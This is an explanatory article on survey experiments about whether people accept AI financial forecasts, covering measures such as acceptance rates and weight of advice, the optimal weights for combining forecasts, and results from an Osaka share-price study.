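# How people decide whether to accept or reject an AI's financial forecast: what survey experiments show

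## What the experiments ask people to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now forecast share prices and suggest investments, and members of the public can consult it directly. It affects their money only if they follow it. Economists and psychologists use survey experiments to study whether people do. They show people a forecast from an AI forecasting tool, vary what they tell people about it, and record what people do. An AI forecasting tool is a program that predicts a financial quantity, such as a share price, and shows the prediction to the person making the decision. Older studies call such a program an algorithm.

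In a common version of the task, the participant sees a graph of one company's share price over twelve months. The graph gives no company name or dates, and the experimenters have rescaled the prices to start at 100. The participant forecasts the price 30 days after the line ends. Later, the participant sees the same graph with an AI's forecast beside it and gives a final answer. Suppose the participant first said 110 and the AI's forecast is 120. A participant who answers 110 again has ignored the AI's forecast, one who answers 120 has adopted it fully, and one who answers 114 has moved part of the way toward it.

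Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, ran this task online in December 2020 and analysed the answers of 288 students at Osaka University. Each student played a financial advisor whose company had built a forecasting algorithm. The researchers told them the algorithm's average error and that it had learned from the share prices of 83 leading companies between 2000 and 2020. Each student worked through 20 graphs of shares from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in two sets of ten. Within a set, students forecast all ten prices alone, then forecast them again in a different order with the algorithm's forecasts on the screen. The students did not learn during these rounds how any forecast had turned out, so they could not revise their opinion of the algorithm as they went.

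The task can show how people treat a forecast even if nobody can forecast the price very well. Readers who have studied finance may object that if share prices already reflect all available information, a past price chart is useless, and so is advice about it. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), who use nearly the same task in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, reply that many participants in earlier experiments treated prices, or at least their direction, as predictable even after the experimenters had told them that the series moved at random.

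### The judge-advisor design

The sequence of first answer, advice and final answer comes from research on how people take advice from each other. Researchers call it the judge-advisor system and credit it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" makes the final decision. The "advisor" supplies an estimate of the same quantity but has no say in that decision. Because the advice can be just a number on a screen, the design carried over easily from human advisors to programs. According to Hanaki and colleagues, most experiments on how people use algorithmic advice follow this design.

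Participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's forecast so that experimenters can measure how far they move towards it. If a participant saw a forecast of 120 straight away and answered 118, nobody could tell whether the AI had persuaded them or they would have said 118 anyway. If they had first answered 110, the experimenter could see the move to 118. The advice and the answers also have to be in the same units, so an experimenter who asks for a price has to show a price rather than, say, a recommendation to buy.

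However, the design makes people form an opinion and write it down before they hear from the AI, while someone who asks a chatbot about a share may not have an opinion yet. Having their own number to defend could well change how people behave.

### Choosing, revising and imagining

Experiments differ in what participants can submit as their final forecast. In a take-it-or-leave-it choice, participants must submit either their own first forecast or the AI's, which lets researchers calculate an acceptance rate, the share of cases in which people adopt the AI's forecast. Under free revision, participants can enter any number. Tse and colleagues used both formats, one for each set of ten graphs.

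Whether participants can revise their forecast freely or must either accept or reject the AI's can change what the experimenter concludes about the same person. A participant might forecast 110, see the AI's forecast of 120, and then think that about 113 is right. If they can revise freely, they enter 113, and the experimenter sees that the AI had some influence. If they must choose between the two forecasts, they will probably keep 110 because it is closer to 113, and the experimenter will record a complete rejection of the AI's forecast.

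Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a price will rise or fall. When the advice agrees with the participant's first choice, there is almost nothing to observe. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants made yes-or-no decisions and saw a machine-learning model's advice only when it contradicted them, which they knew in advance. In an earlier trial run with ten students, nobody changed an answer that the model agreed with, which suggested that those cases were uninformative. Leaving them out saves time, but the resulting acceptance rate covers only disagreements, so it will look low beside a rate from a study that also counts cases where person and machine agreed from the start.

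Free revision also works for decisions with many parts. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, using a table of each product's past returns and risk. The participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own freely. All of them belonged to workplace pension plans in which employees choose the investments and bear the risk, so the task resembled a decision they already faced. The advice was generated in spring 2024 by GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that were among the best at the time but are now well behind newer ones.

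The cheapest method is a written scenario. Participants read a short description, such as one in which a bank's AI expects a fund to gain 6% next year, and report how likely they would be to act on the forecast. There is no actual outcome, so nobody gains or loses anything. Scenarios let researchers ask about situations they could not stage, such as the loss of someone's retirement savings. However, they record only people's guesses about their own behaviour, which are weaker evidence than the behaviour itself.

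The methods overlap. The Osaka students acted out a scenario, with no real clients or employer, and the Korean participants invested an imaginary balance. But both groups could earn real money from their answers.

### Who sees what

To learn whether a feature of a forecast affects people's decisions, experimenters show it to some people and not others, chosen at random. This random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as how much people enjoy gambling. If the groups then differ in their behavior by more than chance would explain, the feature caused the difference.

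Choi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see a recommendation for either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio, with or without a short written explanation. This gave four groups of 100, each with equal numbers of men and women and of younger and older people. The difference between the portfolios that people finally chose was about 37% as large as the difference between the two recommended portfolios. Because the assignment was random, the recommendations must have caused that difference in people's choices.

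In the same study, participants who wrongly believed that their original portfolio was better than the AI's directed less of their revision toward the AI's advice. The researchers describe this link but do not claim that overconfidence caused the resistance. They could not assign overconfidence at random, and they asked about these beliefs after the decision, when participants who had already dismissed the advice may have been looking for a justification.

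In a between-person comparison, each group sees only one version. Hanaki and colleagues used this design to study the source of advice. One group could get forecasts from an algorithm, another from professional securities analysts and a third from students, and nobody knew that the other sources existed. If participants had seen all three, they might have compared the labels and guessed what the study was about. The design requires a larger sample, because people differ a great deal in how readily they take any advice, and those differences make it harder to detect the effect of the source.

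In a within-person comparison, the same participant responds to more than one version of a task, and experimenters compare the responses. Tiredness and practice can distort the result, so experimenters usually randomise the order. Random order may not be enough if the versions also differ in other ways. In the Osaka experiment, every student did both the take-it-or-leave-it task and the free-revision task in random order, but the two tasks used different graphs. A gap between them could come from the rule or from the graphs, so Tse and colleagues test their hypotheses within each task and do not compare the two. Their main comparisons are between people. They assigned students to six groups of 45 to 50, which differed in how accurate the algorithm was and in whether students could practise first.

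### Paying for good answers

Many of these studies are incentivised experiments, meaning that participants' pay depends on how good their decisions are. Each Osaka student received 500 yen for taking part and could earn up to 1,200 yen more. At the end the experimenters drew one of the 20 graphs at random and paid for the final forecast on it, by this rule:

points = 200 − 10 × (size of the miss, as a percentage of the true price), and never less than zero

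Each point was worth 6 yen. In the earlier example, the participant first said 110 while the AI forecast 120. If the price turned out to be 120, fully accepting the AI's forecast would earn the whole 1,200 yen. A compromise of 114, which misses by 5%, would earn 900, and staying at 110 would earn 700. If the price turned out to be 100 instead, ignoring the AI would earn 600 yen, the compromise 360 and full acceptance nothing. Following the AI therefore earns more only when it brings the participant closer to the actual price, which they don't know when they decide. Because any graph might be the one that counts, they have a reason to take care with all of them.

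In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of the economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) looks for two standards in the studies covered, real incentives and no deception. Experimenters who may not lie about accuracy cannot simply show a good score on half of the screens and a bad score on the other half, so Tse and colleagues needed two algorithms, one designed to do better than people on average and one designed to do worse.

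Paying participants for correct answers can make them more careful in some respects but not others. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment outside finance in which participants could decline to answer. Having an AI to consult made them far less willing to decline. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. These stakes raised the share of correct answers but did not make people significantly more likely to decline. Ten cents is very little, and larger sums might have more effect.

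### Reliance, trust and two terms for opposite findings

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's forecast, whatever the person says about it. Trust is harder to define. Irlenbusch gives the usual definition, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party, and notes that some philosophers doubt whether trust can apply to a machine at all. A person can rely on a forecast without trusting it. For example, someone who knows nothing about shares may copy an AI's forecast because they have nothing better. Economists often write "trust in AI" when they have measured reliance, as does Irlenbusch's own survey, so it helps to check what participants in a given study did.

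Relying more on the AI is not always better. Over-reliance means following the AI more than would give the best expected result, and under-reliance means following it less than that.

Two other terms are common in this literature. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to drop an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than humans. Many writers now also use the term when people rely less on a forecast merely because an algorithm made it, as Önkal and colleagues had found with share prices in 2009. Logg, Minson and Moore responded in 2019 with "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite finding, that people rely more on the same advice when told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* describes a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical review) of this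 evidence, covering 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants.

### How many people use AI for money questions

Some Americans already have to decide whether to accept financial guidance from AI. The polling company Gallup and the financial services firm Edward Jones surveyed 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over between March 20 and April 6, 2026, according to Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026). Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Gallup's own account of the poll, reports that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so roughly 14% of all adults had used AI for it, somewhat fewer than the 20% in Fortune's headline.

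Confidence in AI's expertise on managing money is much less common. Only 3% of American adults have a great deal of confidence in it, and no more than three in ten have at least some. The pattern is reversed for human financial advisors, in whom 79% of adults have at least some confidence, though only 32% of guidance-seekers had consulted one. About a quarter of guidance-seekers in Generation Z and among millennials had turned to AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers. The younger groups were also more likely to have confidence in it, though well under half did.

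These figures do not prove that people follow advice they distrust. The 18% is a share of guidance-seekers, while the 3% is a share of everyone, so the users may be more confident than the rest. People can also use a tool without following its advice. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring behaviour. It found that 41% of Canadian AI users consult AI for financial advice, and 73% act on what they get. But "acting on" advice can mean anything from moving a pension to opening a savings account, and a survey doesn't show what people would have done without the AI.

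## How to measure reliance, and how much would be right

A person who says they "acted on" an AI's forecast may have changed their decision completely or hardly at all. Experimenters express the change as a number so they can compare people, but different methods of doing this sometimes give conflicting answers. To judge whether someone relied on the AI too much or too little, experimenters must also work out how much reliance would have given the best result.

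### Acceptance rates

The simplest measure suits take-it-or-leave-it choices and up-or-down forecasts:

acceptance rate = cases in which the person submits the AI's forecast ÷ all cases

The main weakness of measuring reliance by agreement is that people can agree with an AI without relying on it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Suppose a person and an AI each predict whether 100 shares will rise or fall. They agree on 70 from the start, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 30. The person's final answers match the AI's on 82 shares, but the AI changed their mind on only 12.

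Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported an agreement fraction, which would be 82% here, and eight reported a switch fraction, which would be 12%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first, which makes the person's reliance 12 out of 30, or 40%.

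The third measure is usually the most informative, because the other two depend on how often the person and the AI happen to agree. Suppose the same person gets a new AI that agrees with them on 90 shares out of 100, and they still switch to its answer in 40% of disagreements. Their agreement fraction rises to 94% and their switch fraction falls to 4%, although they are as willing to follow the AI as before.

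### Weight of advice

When people can enter any number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's forecast that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast)

If someone first forecasts 100, sees the AI's forecast of 110 and settles on 104, they have moved 4 of the 10 points toward the AI's forecast, so the weight is 0.4. The weight is 0 if they do not move and 1 if they adopt the AI's forecast.

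*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the weight depends on the person's starting forecast. A final forecast of 109 gives a weight of 0.9 if they started at 100, and 0 if they started at 109.

A weight of 0.4 would be fairly ordinary. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The students who bought stock forecasts from an algorithm in the experiment by Hanaki and colleagues moved much further, about 80% of the way.

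The formula can produce strange results, though:

| First forecast | AI's forecast | Final forecast | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 104 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 110 | 113 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 110 | 96 | −0.4 |
| 109.5 | 110 | 112 | 5 |
| 110 | 110 | 112 | undefined |

In the fourth row, the person's first forecast is only half a point from the AI's. They then raise it by 2.5 points, perhaps because the agreement made them bolder or because they looked at the graph again. Dividing this small change by the half-point gap gives a weight of 5. In the last row the gap is zero, so the weight can't be calculated.

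A few such rounds can distort a person's average. Suppose someone has three rounds with a weight of 0.4 and one with a weight of 5. Their average is 1.55, so they would seem to typically go well past the AI's forecast. The average falls to 0.55 if the researcher lowers every weight above 1 to 1, and to 0.4 if the researcher drops the round with the weight of 5.

Researchers disagree about how to handle weights outside the range from 0 to 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* lowered all weights above 1 to 1, a common practice, because the researchers saw no reason for anyone to give advice more than 100% of the weight. It reports that people overshoot the advice in about 6% of the cases in the literature. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped weights at 5 instead, to keep cases in which advice made people more confident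 than the advice itself. Hanaki and colleagues based their main figures only on weights between 0 and 1, which left out about 10% of observations, and found a similar pattern when they included them.

Some researchers also ignore the direction of the move and divide its size by the size of the gap. This would give the person in the third row, who moved away from the AI, the same 0.4 as the person in the first row. This method is safe only if researchers first remove anyone who moved away from the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* discarded the 3% of final answers that did not lie between the first answer and the advice.

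Even with clean data, the average weight may not match anyone's behavior. If half of the participants ignore the AI and half move 80% of the way, the average is 0.4, but no one moved 40% of the way. This is a realistic worry, because in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks, such as naming the city in a photograph, people noticeably changed their answers in only 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes four earlier experiments by Soll and Larrick in which people chose one of the two estimates almost half of the time and took the midpoint about 20% of the time. It therefore helps to report how many people did not move at all and how far the others moved.

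### Averaging over people or pooling over rounds

Participants usually make several forecasts, so researchers have to combine many weights into one. They can average each person's weights and then average across people. Alternatively, they can pool all the rounds and use regression to find the single weight, w, that best fits them:

final forecast − first forecast = w × (AI's forecast − first forecast) + error

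The best fit is the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors. It is a weighted average of the weights from the separate rounds, with each round counted in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the AI's. A round with a gap of 40 counts 16 times as much as one with a gap of 10, and a round with a gap of half a point hardly counts. For the person with three ordinary rounds and one odd one, if the ordinary rounds all have gaps of 10, regression gives 0.40 without any capping or dropping.

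In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) argue for replacing the usual ratios with regression. Their method also estimates how much the weight given to advice varies from person to person, which a single pooled weight doesn't show.

Pooling rounds in a regression and averaging the weights from each round give different answers when people treat large and small gaps differently. For example, someone who forecasts 100, sees an AI forecast of 110 and moves to 102 gives the AI a weight of 0.2. If they start the next round at 100 again, see 140 and move to 132, the weight is 0.8. The average is 0.5, but the regression gives 0.76 because the round with the larger gap counts more.

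Something similar happened in an experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. As part of a university course assignment, 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After each first forecast they saw a recommendation and could revise their answer. The screen attributed the recommendation to the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, though the researchers had set all the numbers in advance. The two methods gave these weights for rounds with a single source:

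| Stated source | Pooled over rounds | Averaged over people |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

These results don't reliably show whether people relied on enterprise AI most or least. It ranks highest by pooled weight but lowest by average. The 95% confidence interval for its pooled weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and the differences between the averages could easily be due to chance. Each source also came with different tasks, in an order that was the same for everyone.

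For the averages, Liu and Sinchaisri dropped rounds in which the first forecast was within five units of the recommendation and limited weights to between 0 and 1, but changing these rules barely altered the results. The pooled weights are higher than the averages because people tended to move a larger fraction of the way to the recommendation when their first forecast was far from it. Perhaps they had been guessing and knew it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes an experiment by Minson and colleagues in which people instead gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. Pooling data like that would tend to give a lower figure than averaging.

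The average better measures how a typical person treats a typical forecast. The pooled weight is probably more informative about the financial consequences, because large disagreements change decisions the most. Ideally, researchers would choose one as the main measure before seeing the data and report both.

Regression can also separate the influence of two advisors. In rounds where participants saw both AI recommendations, Liu and Sinchaisri estimated a weight of 0.37 on enterprise AI, 0.28 on personal AI and 0.35 on the person's own first forecast.

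### Asking people how much they trust the AI

Researchers can also ask people to rate how much they trust the AI, or how likely they would be to follow it, on a scale such as 1 to 7, and average the answers. These ratings are easy to collect and don't require people to make a first forecast. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers collected ratings of some kind as well as data on behaviour.

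Raees and Papangelis warn that ratings do not show whether people rely on the AI when they should. Someone might rate an AI highly because it keeps agreeing with them, whether or not it is right. Measuring what people would pay for a forecast may not solve this problem, since Hanaki and colleagues found no significant link between that amount and how far people then moved towards the forecast. Ratings can still help explain why people behaved as they did.

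### The best weight on the AI's forecast

To say that someone should have moved further, an experimenter has to know how accurate the person and the AI are. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning their forecasts are not too high or too low on average. Let h be the typical size of the person's errors, measured as the root mean square (square the errors, average them and take the square root), and let a be the same measure for the AI's errors. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if the two forecasters nearly always miss in the same direction and in proportion.

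If the person puts a weight of w on the AI's forecast and 1 − w on their own, their final error is a mixture of the two errors in the same proportions. The average squared error is then:

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best weight on the AI = (h² − rha) ÷ (h² + a² − 2rha)

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits these "optimal" weights to Bates and Granger, who proposed them in 1969 for combining statistical forecasts.

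Take a person whose typical error is 8 and an AI whose typical error is 4. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight is 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8. The person who started at 100 and saw the AI's 110 should have gone to 108, so by stopping at 104 they under-relied on the AI. Repeated over many forecasts, different weights would give these typical errors:

| Weight on the AI | Typical error of the final forecast |
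|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the AI) | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 (best) | 3.6 |
| 1 (adopt the AI's forecast) | 4.0 |

The person's own forecast still deserves a little weight, even though its errors are twice as large, because those errors sometimes offset the AI's. But a person who doesn't know the best weight would do better to copy the AI's forecast than to average the two.

The answer changes if the errors are correlated, which is likely when the person and the AI look at the same price graph. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 48 ÷ 48, or 1, and the person's forecast adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.7, the best weight is about 1.18, so the best final forecast would be almost 112, which is higher than the AI's. This happens because the person tends to make the same mistakes as the AI in an exaggerated form, so if their forecast is far below the AI's, the AI's is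 probably a little too low as well. Overshooting can therefore be reasonable, contrary to the argument for capping weights at 1.

Experimenters should be wary of best weights above 1. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) find in *Too similar to combine?* that weights outside the normal range arise when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights are then very imprecise. Correlations are hard to estimate from a few dozen forecasts. According to *Forecast combinations*, methods that ignore correlations have often done better than methods that try to account for them.

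People can also use a sensible rule and still get the weight wrong because they misjudge their own ability. In Bednarik and Schultze's formula for uncorrelated errors, the best weight depends on the ratio of the AI's average squared error to the person's, which is 16 to 64, or 0.25, in the example above. A person who thinks their own average squared error is a third of its true size would put the ratio at 0.75 and give the AI a weight of only 0.57. Their typical error would be 4.1, slightly worse than if they had copied the AI every time. A low weight may therefore come from a mistaken belief about accuracy rather than a dislike of algorithms.

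### Why acceptance should not match accuracy

If an AI's up-or-down forecasts are right 80% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the shares will do better by accepting all of them than by accepting 80% at random. Someone who always accepts will be right 80% of the time. Someone who accepts 80% at random and chooses the opposite for the rest will be right only 68% of the time, because they will accept a correct forecast in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and reject a wrong one in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

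More generally, if the AI is right with probability p and the person accepts a random fraction q of its forecasts, the person is right with probability:

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

When p is above one half, this rises steadily with q, so without further knowledge the best acceptance rate is 100%. An experimenter who calls 80% acceptance "well calibrated" and 100% over-reliance is wrong, because 80% is too low.

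The usual definition of over-reliance encourages this mistake. In ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. By that standard, someone who always accepts the 80% accurate AI over-relies in 20 cases out of 100, even though they had no way of knowing which 20 forecasts were wrong.

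Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. But most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

People who know something should sometimes reject the AI's forecast, but less often than one might think. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI will be right about 73% of the time, so the person should always accept its forecast. If the person has a reason to be 90% sure about a particular share, the AI will be right in only 31% of disagreements, and they should keep their own answer. If they have such knowledge about one share in ten and none about the rest, they should accept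 the AI's forecast in about 95% of all disagreements. They would then be right 81% of the time, compared with 80% if they always accepted it.

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether people reject the right forecasts. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times, and the AI is right 70 times and the person 30. If the person accepts the AI's forecast in 70 cases chosen at random, they will be right about 58 times. Someone who could tell exactly when the AI was wrong would also accept 70 forecasts, but would be right all 100 times. Guo and colleagues call the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss", and the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss". Because both are measured in payoff, a deviation that barely lowers the payoff counts as a small error.

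A reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, found that participants accepted more advice than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and telling participants to trust the AI less would not have fixed that. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) mentions a related finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues, that people over-rely on algorithms when their own insights are more valuable and under-rely when they are less so. Such people could give an algorithm the right weight on average while misjudging it in nearly every case.

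All of this assumes that every correct answer is worth the same. For example, buying a share might gain $1 when the AI's forecast of a rise is right and lose $5 when it is wrong. Buying on the advice of an 80% accurate AI would then lose 20 cents on average, so a person may decline to buy even if they fully believe the stated accuracy.

### When nobody can forecast the price well

The right amount of reliance is hard to determine for share price forecasts, because share prices may be close to unpredictable. If a price moves at random, the best forecast for next month is roughly today's price. A participant could then ignore the AI, submit the last price on the graph and do better than almost every other participant.

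To see what this does to the benchmark, suppose that a share typically moves by 8% over 30 days and that nobody can foresee the direction. The person's forecasts typically differ from the last price by 6%, and the AI's by 3%, for reasons unrelated to each other or to what happens next. The person's typical error is then 10 and the AI's about 8.5. The errors have a correlation of about 0.75, because both forecasters miss the same unforeseeable price change. The best weight on the AI is 0.8, as in the earlier example with uncorrelated errors, but getting it right matters much less:

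| Final forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Person's own forecast | 10.0 |
| Weight of 0.4 on the AI | 8.9 |
| Weight of 0.8 on the AI | 8.4 |
| AI's forecast | 8.5 |
| Last price on the graph | 8.0 |

Under the payment rule that Hanaki and colleagues used, students could earn 1,200 yen for ten perfect forecasts. Moving from a weight of 0.4 to the best weight would earn a student about 20 yen more over all ten. An experimenter could describe the student with a weight of 0.4 as under-relying by half, but the student could reasonably consider the difference in earnings negligible.

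The best weight also varies a lot between participants, so a weight of 0.8 could be right for one and wrong for another. In this example, the AI's forecast is useful only because it is closer to the last price than the person's. For someone whose first forecast is the last price, the best weight is zero, and any movement towards the AI is over-reliance.

Real share prices may not be quite this unpredictable, but the results of Hanaki and colleagues suggest that the problem matters in practice. Their participants could earn up to 20 points per forecast and lost one point for each percentage point of error. Their scores rose over their first attempt by an average of only 0.069 points when they received the algorithm's forecast, compared with 0.499 points when they did not. The comparison is imperfect, because people who were willing to pay more were more likely to get the forecast. Still, participants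 moved about 80% of the way towards advice that seems to have barely helped them.

Experimenters who use real share prices can at least report how accurate the last price would have been as a forecast, alongside the accuracy of the participants and the AI. If the AI does not beat the last price, giving its forecast a high weight is hard to count as good judgement. Experimenters could instead invent a price series with a pattern that the AI can detect. The benefit of following the AI would then be large enough to measure, but the task would look less like investing.

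## Telling people how accurate the AI is

How much someone should rely on an AI depends on its accuracy, which participants can't judge if they never learn how its forecasts turned out. Many experimenters therefore give them a figure, called the stated accuracy. For up-or-down forecasts, this is usually the percentage the AI gets right. For prices, it is often the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the AI's errors, each as a percentage of the true price. An AI that misses three prices by 2%, 4% and 9% has a mean absolute percentage error of 5%.

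People ought to follow an accurate AI much more closely than an inaccurate one, but in several experiments the stated accuracy had less effect than it should have. Possible reasons include people not knowing how accurate their own forecasts are or how to interpret a percentage.

### A good algorithm and a bad one

In the Osaka share-price experiment, Tse and colleagues told about half of the 288 students that the algorithm's mean absolute percentage error was around 4.9%, and the rest that it was around 18.4%. Both figures were true, because the researchers had built two algorithms and measured their errors on a large set of past share prices. For a share that ends at 100, the good algorithm would miss by about 5 on average and the bad one by about 18.

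Within each half, one group went straight to the main task. A second group first practised on ten graphs of the same kind, then saw the actual prices and the size of their own errors. The third group did the same, but also saw the algorithm's forecasts and errors beside their own.

The table shows how much the students relied on the algorithm in the main task, measured by the acceptance rate under take-it-or-leave-it and by the weight of advice under free revision.

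| Practice | Good algorithm, take it or leave it | Good algorithm, free revision | Bad algorithm, take it or leave it | Bad algorithm, free revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.476 | 0.469 |
| Saw own errors | 0.481 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Saw own and algorithm's errors | 0.552 | 0.482 | 0.277 | 0.168 |

Without practice, students who could enter any number moved about halfway toward the algorithm's forecast, whether the algorithm was good or bad. The bad algorithm's stated error was almost four times the good one's, yet the difference in reliance was not statistically significant. Groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a modest effect of stated accuracy, but the effect was clearly much smaller than the gap in accuracy would suggest.

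In the take-it-or-leave-it task, by contrast, students accepted significantly more of the good algorithm's forecasts (62%) than of the bad one's (48%). The results may differ because a forced choice can turn a small difference of opinion into a complete acceptance or rejection. The two tasks also used different graphs, which may have contributed.

Following the bad algorithm cost students money. In the take-it-or-leave-it task, the average error of students who had not practised rose from 8.2% to 10.3% after they saw its forecasts. Under the payment rule, an increase of that size lowers pay by roughly 130 yen out of a possible 1,200.

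After each task, the students compared their own accuracy with the algorithm's on a scale from −5 (far less accurate) to 5 (far more accurate). Among students without practice, average ratings were −1.0 and −0.4 in the group with the good algorithm, and −0.7 and −0.5 in the group with the bad one. Both groups thought they were slightly less accurate than their algorithm, and the stated error made no significant difference to their ratings.

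Perhaps the stated error made the task seem harder to students. On hearing that a purpose-built algorithm misses by 18%, they may conclude that share prices are very hard to predict and that their own forecasts must be at least as far off. Moving halfway toward the algorithm's forecast would then be reasonable. Tse and colleagues asked students for a comparison with the algorithm rather than an estimate of their own error, so the data can't confirm this.

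### What practice changed

The students learned from practice that they missed by about 8% on average, compared with 4.9% for the good algorithm and 18.4% for the bad one. They relied less on both algorithms, even though the good one was more accurate than they were.

Students who had seen only their own errors accepted 20% of the bad algorithm's forecasts, compared with 48% without practice, and their average rating of themselves rose from −0.7 to 1.2. For the good algorithm, acceptance fell from 62% to 48%. Under free revision, the fall in reliance on the good algorithm was not statistically significant.

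However, practice also made students respond far more to the difference between the algorithms. Under free revision, the gap in reliance between the good and the bad algorithm was 0.05 without practice and 0.26 among students who had seen their own errors. Both groups saw the same stated accuracy figures, but the second group could compare them with their own errors.

Tse and colleagues describe the lower reliance on the good algorithm as algorithm aversion, because students relied on it less after learning that it did better than they did. They also give another explanation, which seems at least as good. Students who had not practised apparently expected to miss by more than 8%, so for many the practice results were better than expected. If someone's opinion of their own ability rises while the algorithm's accuracy stays the same, they should rely on the algorithm less, even if it is still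 better than they are. Students with larger practice errors also relied more on the good algorithm, as we would expect if they were using what they had learned about their own ability. There was no such relationship for the bad algorithm.

Students who had practised still followed the bad algorithm too much. In the take-it-or-leave-it task, average error rose from 6.6% to 7.8% among those who had seen only their own errors, and from 7.1% to 8.0% among those who had also seen the algorithm's errors. When students could revise their forecasts freely, the revisions of those with the bad algorithm also made their forecasts worse.

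Even a careful person could make this mistake. Under the formula for the best weight, someone whose typical error is 8.1% should move 16% of the way towards the forecast of an algorithm whose typical error is 18.4%, if their errors are unrelated. The students moved 17% of the way. But the best weight falls to zero once the correlation between the errors reaches 0.44, and a correlation that high is quite likely when student and algorithm both miss the same unexpected price changes. The students weren't told the correlation, and few would have known they needed it.

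With the good algorithm, the practised students' take-it-or-leave-it errors fell from 6.8% to 6.1% if they had seen only their own errors, and from 6.5% to 5.8% if they had also seen the algorithm's. The 5.8% was not significantly different from the algorithm's own error, so always following the algorithm would not have helped that group much.

The algorithms performed differently on the practice graphs than on the large set of past prices. The good algorithm missed by 5.9% instead of 4.9%, and the bad one by 10.1% instead of 18.4%. Students who watched the bad algorithm do better than its stated accuracy accepted 28% of its forecasts, compared with 20% among students who had seen only their own errors. When students could revise their forecasts freely, those who had watched the algorithm relied on it no more than the others did. Experimenters who state an algorithm's accuracy and also let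 people observe it should check that the stated figure matches its accuracy on the examples shown. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether people responded to watching the algorithm or to the new figure.

The students played advisors whose own company had built the algorithm, which might also have affected how much they relied on it. Tse and colleagues ran additional sessions without this story. Reliance was higher without the story in one condition and similar in the others.

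### Why a figure for the AI is not enough

To decide how much to rely on an AI's forecast, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. Suppose an AI gets 75% of its up-or-down forecasts right. Someone who disagrees with it should usually accept its forecast if they are right 60% of the time, but keep their own if they are right 85% of the time. For price forecasts, suppose the AI's typical error is 5% and its errors are unrelated to the person's. The best weight on the AI's forecast is then 0.80 for a person whose typical error is 10%, but only about 0.26 for a person whose typical error is 3%.

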